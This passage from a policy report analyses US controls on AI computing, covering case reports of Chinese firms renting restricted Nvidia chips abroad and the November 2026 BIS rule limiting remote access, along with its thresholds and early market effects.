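No court considered CCIA's legal argument, because there was no final rule to challenge. BIS published the proposal despite doubts about its authority, so those doubts can't fully explain the failure. The government's choice of laws explains why the most demanding duties fell on foreign customers or foreign data centers.

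| Measure | Main legal basis | What it asked of an American developer training at home |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and training reports, January 2024 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Nothing beyond showing that it was American |
| Developer and cluster reports, September 2024 | Defense Production Act | Quarterly reports |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Export Control Reform Act | Nothing, unless it sent chips or models abroad |

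Industry opposition was broad, and BIS later used similar arguments about burden when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. There is no public evidence that the comments persuaded BIS to abandon the customer checks. The comments also cannot explain the slow start, because the department had received only 21 of them before it spent more than two years writing a proposal.

Objections from allies probably mattered more for the Diffusion Rule than for the cloud rule. BIS mentioned the diplomatic damage from the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The foreign opposition to the cloud rule in the joint letter came from business associations, not governments, and BIS could have addressed part of it by limiting the reports to countries of concern.

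The change of government ended the training reports and the developer reports, because Trump revoked the order behind them on his first day. It explains less about why the identity checks were not completed, since Trump had ordered them himself and could have completed them. His administration did not oppose all duties on cloud companies, as its November 2026 rule on remote access showed. Congress had also taken up remote access in the Remote Access Security Act.

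Delay made the other problems worse. If the department had met its July 2021 deadline, it would have had three and a half years to answer the comments and finish the rule before Biden left office. Instead, it published the proposal so late that it had less than nine months between the end of the comment period and the inauguration. By then it had also combined a check on millions of small accounts with a report on a few very large ones, so objections to the check also delayed the report.

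A training cap for American developers, if set by executive order, could also be revoked by a new president, as Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and it could also grant the power to halt training runs, which Heim and colleagues found that existing law lacks.

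## Case reports of restricted chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, US export rules barred Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from buying Nvidia's best AI chips, but let them rent those chips outside China from non-Chinese owners. Journalists and officials have described several of these rentals in detail. These cases are the best real-world evidence of what developers do when a government restricts their computing power but leaves one way around the restriction.

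### Shenzhen University and INF Tech

In the smallest rental, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Reuters reported the purchase in August 2024 after finding it in one of more than 50 public tender documents its reporters read. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon may not have known who was using it. The purchase was legal because BIS didn't treat renting as an export. Amazon said it followed US law, and the report led to no known penalty.

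At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, $28,000 buys about 10,000 H100-hours, enough for 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A provider enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have no reason to look at an account that small.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented many more chips from Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes the Wall Street Journal investigation that revealed the deal. Indosat bought 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, each with 72 chips (2,304 in total), for about $100 million. The seller, a California server maker called Aivres, had also found INF Tech as the customer. Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF Tech had signed, and had the servers running in Jakarta by October 2025.

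PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* summarizes the same investigation but says the servers went to China. They more likely went to Jakarta, because lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal, and they are very unlikely to have said that about an unlicensed shipment to China. PC Gamer adds that Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

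INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks. Neither company is known to have faced a penalty. A former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the government a chance to examine the customer. The order exceeded the roughly 1,700 chips that buyers could import without a license under the rule, but BIS had dropped the rule five months before the servers were in place.

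### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the 500 racks of chips would cost around $2.5 billion, and Aivres would again supply them. The order was worth roughly 25 times as much as the hardware Aolani had at the time, which was worth about $100 million. It was unclear who was paying.

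The Wall Street Journal reported the plan in March 2026, citing people familiar with it. Aolani had already been renting H100 servers to ByteDance for a year, and the first payments for the new cluster had reportedly been made. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. Nvidia had no objection and said the export rules allow clouds outside the restricted countries "by design". ByteDance wasn't on the Entity List, so the deal was legal until the US rule of November 2026 restricted such rentals.

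Indosat knew its customer was INF Tech, and Aolani knew its customer was ByteDance. Neither customer needed a shell company, because the providers had no legal reason to refuse them. Identity checks would have made no difference without a rule about which customers to turn away. The two cases support the idea that a provider gets to know a customer when it has to buy tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips for them.

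### Moonshot AI, from Thailand to Europe

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, looked for chips in several places within a few months. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on benchmarks. Days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post of breaking US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and reports his claim that it had used other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training.

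Kratsios didn't name the Thai provider or give a number of chips, and published no evidence. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). The post also combined two acts with different legal status. Acquiring the servers without a license could have been a violation, but it was generally legal for users in China to use chips located in Thailand. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House hadn't coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department.

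A few days after the post, BIS's enforcement staff began drawing up two lists, one of countries with black markets that send restricted chips into China and one of countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because it covered legal business. It also suggests that in mid-2026 the US government lacked good information on who was renting which chips, a year and a half after it gave up its plan to make providers report large foreign training runs.

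Moonshot then turned to Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the search on November 6, when American law still allowed it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for serving users but also asked about training clusters. Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) at a data center in Indonesia. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped the deal the week the US announced its new rule.

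A fourth report concerns chips inside China, where Nvidia can't sell them without a license. *Moonshot AI rented Nvidia’s top chips in China, Bloomberg reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal signed in August 2026, based on financing documents that Bloomberg saw. Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, which Bloomberg calculated was about 350% above the going rate in the United States. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a distributor of drones, borrowed $30 million from a Beijing bank to buy them, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

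Moonshot disputes the documents, saying that it has no business relationship with the owner and took no part in the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said that the Chinese firms were not their customers. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether anyone had obtained an export license. If the documents are accurate, the price suggests that restricted chips were much cheaper for a Chinese developer to rent abroad than at home.

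### Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the largest and most disputed case. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

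According to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026), Megaspeed operated in Malaysia through an affiliate, Speedmatrix, which brought its own servers into rented data centers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL, as cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). In that arrangement, YTL was only the landlord, and its tenant was Speedmatrix, not Alibaba, which was reportedly using the chips.

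The rentals were legal only if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports from company filings that Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed, and that the only listed officers of both companies are two Singapore citizens. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

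Other evidence suggests that Megaspeed has closer links to China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. An ownership test based on 25% of the shares wouldn't cover a lender in Alibaba's position, so a provider or regulator would also have to look at loans.

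The filings also don't make clear who ran the company. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left the post of managing director in late 2023, according to media reports, but US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's government calls Huang a former "key controller" of Megaspeed. Police there warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down this role, but found insufficient evidence of offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases.

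According to a joint statement by Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) lawyers and investigators, Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring, rather than journalism, turned up suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation, which continues.

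Nvidia tried to count Megaspeed's chips in late 2025 at the government's request. It found about 86,000 and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said, without giving a number, that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The location of tens of thousands of chips remained in doubt for months, even though the chip maker and two governments cooperated. A register of chip ownership would need regular inspections to avoid the same problem.

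### What the clusters could train

Each B200 in the INF Tech and ByteDance deals can do about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 2.5 times as many as an H100. At 40% utilization, a 90-day run would use:

INF Tech: 2,304 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

ByteDance: 36,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The table compares these runs with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It also includes the disputed servers in Qingyang, assuming the usual eight chips per server and the same speed per chip.

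| Cluster | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Share of Grok 4's total | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingyang servers (disputed) | 256 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.4% | 12.5 years |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4% | 17 months |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10^26 | 56% | 33 days |

Of the three clusters, only ByteDance's could exceed a 10^26 FLOP cap within a year. It could match Grok 4's training compute in a little over five months. All three could exceed 10^24 FLOP in less than 90 days.

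The reported size of the ByteDance cluster, about 90,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion, is plausible. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that an Indonesian site with 84,000 H100-equivalents cost $2.7 billion, including the building. The 90-day totals are maximums for training, because any chips that serve users aren't available for a training run. According to Reuters' summary of the Journal's report, ByteDance also wanted the chips to meet customer demand.

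Megaspeed's 136,000 chips could have done about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if each was as fast as an H100. But they were split among several data centers and several customers, so probably no single developer had them all.

### Why host countries want the business

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Hwang (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, attributes Malaysia's appeal partly to cheap land and electricity. Hwang also cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. Some of these data centers depend on Chinese demand.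 A host government that turned Chinese customers away would lose investment to its neighbors and gain little, unless the United States threatened to cut off its supply of chips.

Malaysia's controls apply to chips that leave the country. Importing AI chips requires no permit, but since July 2025 companies have needed one under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through Malaysia to another country. Lying to customs about such goods is also a serious offense. These rules don't affect a Chinese company that uses chips in Johor over the internet, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

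The trade ministry visits data centers, including those where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but it said in November 2026 that a visit didn't mean it had cleared the company. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry was working with customs officers to find out whether any of the imported chips had left Malaysia. Commerce had begun its investigation roughly two years or more earlier.

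Malaysia has since moved toward supervising how chips are used as well. The trade minister told data center operators to comply with the new US restrictions, and the government prepared an advisory for them about companies on US blacklists. Park (2026), also for iNews24, reports that Malaysia is considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips. Malaysia could use such a law to enforce a cap on AI training if the government chose to include one.

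Singapore says it doesn't enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does prosecute fraud and dishonesty under its own laws. The head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is on trial there over an alleged smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Singapore can use these laws against a buyer who lies to a server maker about where the machines will go. A provider that openly rents chips to a Chinese company hasn't told that lie, so Singapore would need to pass a new law or sign an agreement to stop the rental for a foreign government.

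### Chinese companies inside the United States

Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in the United States. *China's Nvidia Loophole*, in The Information, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, had sought a similar deal with other providers. Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States. All of this was legal because the chips never left the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) said that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

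A US regulator can supervise ByteDance's rental of Oracle machines in the United States much more easily than a rental in Johor. Oracle is an American company with American staff, and BIS could have required it to report ByteDance's training runs under the rule proposed in January 2024. Heim and Egan preferred to keep Chinese customers on American machines for the same reason. A training cap that applied to every large run in the United States would cover these customers without a separate rule for China.

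### Renting and smuggling

A rented chip stays in a data center outside China, where its owner can disconnect the customer, while a smuggled chip is in China, out of reach of the seller and the US government. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) argues for allowing remote rental partly for this reason. It says that the United States can monitor what Chinese developers do on rented chips and cut them off almost instantly, and that the profits go to American companies.

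The argument works well for Oracle but less well for Megaspeed, because the US government had no customer account to close in Malaysia and could act only through Nvidia, Singapore's police or threats to the chip supply. In the Thai case, the US government hasn't publicly named a provider. No one routinely monitors a foreign provider's customers unless the law requires it.

The two routes can start with the same company, which is why investigators found them hard to separate in Megaspeed's case. Grunewald notes that in most alleged smuggling cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need. The same was true of Aolani, whose planned rental was legal. Comparing a company's purchases with the data center space available to it can help distinguish smuggling from rental. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which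 would need over 100 megawatts of power, while all of Thailand's data centers together have only a few hundred megawatts.

The number of chips that reached China illegally is uncertain. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags* and *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there, excluding the slower chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A gigawatt and a half would power about 1 million H100s, or chips equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s if all were as efficient as those at Oracle's Batam site. Chinese companies legally owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of just over 5% of the world total.

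The figure of 1.5 gigawatts comes from SemiAnalysis's model of where chips go after production. To support the figure, Nanos and co-authors published an analysis of trade statistics. China records imports by the country that made them, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships to. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

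That gap alone doesn't show smuggling, since the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Stronger evidence is that the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that this trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

The estimate has several weaknesses:

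- At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, $11 billion buys only about 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts depends on earlier years or on private data.
- SemiAnalysis sells access to its model, so outsiders can't fully check it.
- Some of the imports may be legal. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered China since the US government began to allow their sale in December 2025. At eight chips and $400,000 per server, they would be worth about $2 billion.
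- An average price can't show how many of the servers contained AI chips.

Grunewald's total is somewhat lower, with smuggled and remotely rented chips together making up almost half of China's AI computing power. Criminal cases also suggest that the trade is large. The US government has charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is therefore good, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure could be far too high or too low.

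Smuggling matters more for a treaty than for a domestic cap, because American developers can buy chips legally. A treaty between the United States and China would have to account for perhaps a million chips in China that no seller has recorded as being there.

### How far the cases apply to a general cap

Moonshot's search shows how quickly a developer can look for chips in another country when one source becomes risky. American developers could do the same, and Malaysia may already have enough chips for one of them. DayOne's Nusajaya site, whose users are unknown, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in less than two months.

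No Chinese law stopped Moonshot or ByteDance from training abroad. The restriction came from the US government, which has no direct authority over them. A US cap on training could apply to American developers wherever they train. A run moved abroad would then be harder to detect but still illegal, and American courts could still reach the developer's managers, staff and investors.

These cases are least encouraging about detection, because none is known to have started with a report from a cloud provider. Reuters found the Shenzhen purchase in tender documents, the Wall Street Journal uncovered the INF Tech and ByteDance deals, and Bloomberg saw documents on the Qingyang servers. Commerce found Megaspeed through its own monitoring, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025, at least five months after the investigation began. A developer could have finished a 90-day training run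 in that time.

Providers had no duty to report these customers, so their silence is weak evidence of how they would behave under a law that required it. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the rentals that reporters found, and nobody can count the rest. Paper trails and people willing to talk helped journalists, and there would be plenty of both if a leading American developer moved a training run abroad.

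The US government influences foreign sites mostly through their supply of chips. All the foreign clusters in these cases used Nvidia hardware, and a company on Nvidia's "no sell" list can't easily expand. A ban on sales can't stop a training run that is already under way, because the company's existing chips keep working, but it has more effect over time. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the share held by a provider that can't buy more chips will fall by about 70% in a year.

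Heim and colleagues propose a "club" in which only countries that supervise their cloud companies can import the best chips. The club would use the same influence to enforce a general cap on AI training abroad. This would require a government willing to lose chip sales, and as of August 2026 the Commerce Department had shelved a draft rule to restrict them to Malaysia and Thailand.

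## The 2026 US rule on remote access and its first weeks

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to limit how much AI computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Supplying them with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s from restricted American chips in a foreign data center now requires a license. This is the first binding US limit on rented AI computing, since BIS never finished its 2024 reporting rule or enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. By December 5, the limit had been in force for 16 days, and data centers that already had such customers still had more than ten weeks to apply for a license.

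### The steps before it

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for selling certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) include a know-your-customer duty, which requires the company that receives the chips to screen its users and prevent unauthorized remote access. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. Exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, and an American laboratory must test every shipment.

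The rule made data center operators inside China responsible for keeping out customers the US government wants excluded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can check whether the operators do this. A buyer can move the chips after import or hide the user behind a shell company, and China deliberately shares technology between civilian companies and its armed forces.

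Also in January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would treat some remote access to controlled technology as an export that needs a license. That would overturn BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The Senate had not passed the bill by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending.

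On May 31, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license to buy advanced chips, wherever they operate. The subsidiaries could still rent the same chips. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the license requirement to November 2023 and says the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left doubt about it.

BIS closed most of that gap in November without waiting for the Senate. It issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) discloses that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response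 to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned a week after BIS released it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### What triggers the license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still doesn't treat every rental as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the new rule narrows the old position without completely reversing it. The license is for moving the chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires one for any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country when a company has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that will give significant computing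 power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious signs. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. In 2024 BIS proposed the same duty to identify customers, which it later dropped. The duty now applies to a much smaller group of companies.

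The headquarters test could be hard to apply. For example, a supplier that read only Megaspeed's Singapore filings would have found no Chinese headquarters and no sign of Alibaba's reported loan. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data center that supplies a reseller has to consider both the reseller and its customers.

A license may become necessary long after the chips arrive. For example, a Thai data center might buy 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later offer 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The original sale would not need a license on this ground, but the change of use would. BIS places the duty to obtain the license on the owner or operator of the data center, or on another party making the transfer. A landlord whose tenant brings its own servers may therefore also be responsible.

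Some data centers were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. These data centers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening their supply of new chips, which is its main influence over a data center in another country. BIS will consider applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two provisions against evasion. First, BIS counts "linked data centers" as a single data center. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 H100s for the same customer in each of three connected buildings. Second, BIS has removed an exemption that often applies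 to foreign products with a small share of American parts, so installing a chip in a foreign-made server doesn't exempt it from the rule.

The definition of linked sites sets no minimum connection speed, unlike the one BIS proposed in 2024 for developers' reports. It could therefore cover the slow connections that low-communication training uses. But if a developer splits a run between two unrelated providers, each may not know that the other is involved, in which case neither would have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

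### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. It reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and to Alibaba, which runs online stores.

A data center operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, so counting chips and checking the owner is no longer enough. Companies train recommender systems as well as run them, so a classifier that only separates training from other work wouldn't show whether the exemption applied. A customer could also use chips for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night. The operator would probably have to rely on a declaration from the customer and compare it with activity on the chips,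 as Heim and colleagues suggest.

A training cap could have the same weakness if lawmakers exempted particular uses. A provider could enforce a cap on how much computing power a customer holds from its billing records, but any exemption would require it to classify workloads as well.

### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million aggregate TPP. For H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

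12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

758 × 989 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 333 million seconds, or 10.6 years

This assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, the run would take 4.2 years, but the TPP would hardly change, so a customer can't get under the limit by switching formats.

The next table gives the same measure for several clusters of newer chips, calculated at 40,000 TPP per chip, 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization. Introl reports that the Tencent contracts are worth $1.2 billion and run through Datasection, a Japanese provider.

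| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the disputed Qingyang cluster | 256 | 10 million | 0.85 times | 45 days |
| Largest allowed without a license | 300 | 12 million | Equal | 39 days |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 | 92 million | 7.7 times | 5 days |
| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 600 million | 50 times | 19 hours |
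| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.44 billion | 120 times | 8 hours |

The large rentals that journalists uncovered all far exceed the rule's limit. But a Chinese company can still rent 300 of the newer chips without needing this license and, in less than six weeks, pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

The low threshold leaves a wide safety margin for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Finishing one in 90 days takes 43 times the permitted TPP, which is why the earlier example needed 43 accounts. BIS has no register that adds up what one Chinese company rents from different providers, so it has to rely on this margin to limit runs split across them.

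Because of this margin, the rule affects much more than frontier training. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that the threshold covers almost any AI data center. A site with 760 H100s needs only about 1.1 megawatts. BIS intends this breadth because it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models.

The wording leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to several customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in some places to "an entity" that receives significant computing power and in others to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s at one data center, they exceed the threshold together, but none exceeds it alone. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up chips key issues for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

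### A separate license for five countries

BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. This requirement applies regardless of who rents the computing power, so a Malaysian bank that wants its own AI servers now needs a license even if no Chinese company will ever use them.

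American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. They still need a license to supply Chinese companies with computing power above the 12 million TPP threshold. For example, Oracle could use the exemption to import chips for its site in Batam, Indonesia, but would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s there to ByteDance.

The Commerce Department can add countries to the list. It also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion. This comes close to the "club" that Heim and colleagues proposed. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, and BIS could supervise the market more easily if the American companies took a larger share of it.

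### November 16 to December 4

Moonshot's search for chips in Europe became public ten days before BIS filed the rule, and the company dropped its Indonesian deal the week of the announcement.

Banks and chip suppliers reacted within days. Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, summarizes two reports. On November 25, Bloomberg reported that banks had frozen billions of dollars in loans for Asian data centers linked to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. On November 26, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipments to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. On December 1, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* described the suspension as temporary.

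Nanos and colleagues write that by December 4, data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers in the region that they couldn't deliver servers already on order.

SemiAnalysis, Nanos's firm, has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to the news summary *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). That is about five times the cost of the hardware in ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. But the figure combines delays with cancellations, and a shipment Nvidia has paused for a month is very different from a project a bank has abandoned. The total may shrink if BIS starts to grant licenses, or grow as the February deadline approaches.

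It is less clear who will use the space that Chinese tenants leave. Providers could look for Western tenants, and American-owned buyers can still import chips to the region. On November 24, Garcia Herrero said to watch for US hyperscalers moving into that space. Western developers were short of chips before the rule, so providers may find new tenants quickly if they can keep their machines and loans.

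### Separating the effects

These early reports can't show whether a limit on rentals works, because BIS introduced two controls on the same day. The halt in shipments covered the four Southeast Asian countries where chips now require a license regardless of who uses them. Nvidia might have stopped deliveries there even if BIS had imposed no limit on Chinese customers. Pressure from Congress over smuggling also gave Nvidia a reason to be careful.

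The frozen loans are better evidence about the rental limit, since Bloomberg linked them to specific Chinese customers. But those projects were in Asia too, and some would also have had trouble importing servers.

A better test is to compare places where different controls apply.

| Location of the data center | License to import chips for any customer | License to supply Chinese companies above 12 million TPP |
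|---|---|---|
| United States | No import into a foreign country | No |
| Japan or Finland | No new requirement | Yes |
| The five listed countries | Yes, unless the buyer is American-owned | Yes |

Garcia Herrero reports that companies were already reviewing deals in Japan, and that ByteDance's data centers in Finland might be affected. If Chinese customers lose capacity in those countries, the limit on rentals is a likely cause. If they lose it only in Southeast Asia, the license for importing chips probably matters more. If Chinese companies move to American sites, which they can still use from abroad, that would suggest that foreign providers were obeying the limit. But the move would also leave Chinese developers with much of the computing power they had before.

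None of the early reports describes a cloud provider investigating a customer, finding a hidden Chinese owner and closing the account. Nvidia and the banks acted first, and they could rely on what they already knew about large projects. The rule's first weeks have shown that suppliers and lenders will avoid a customer they know is restricted, but not yet whether cloud providers can find one that hides its ownership.

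### Criticism from operators, lawyers and analysts

Data center operators faced a deadline without instructions for meeting it. An executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). BIS can publish guidance quickly, and will need to if it wants providers to apply by February.

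Morrison Foerster raises a more serious legal problem. The law firm considers "contestable" BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers. Providers had relied for years on BIS's earlier opinions. To keep an existing Chinese customer, a provider now has to apply for a license, which discloses the contract to BIS. If BIS might treat the earlier service as a violation, the provider has a reason to end the contract quietly instead. A training cap would need to protect companies that disclose past activity that was legal at the time.

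The costs fall heavily on companies outside the United States and China. Garcia Herrero calculates that Southeast Asian data centers have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) since 2023. Banks in the region supplied 31% of this, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. She considers Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators linked to China, especially exposed because their main tenants now need licenses and they can't use the exemption for American companies.

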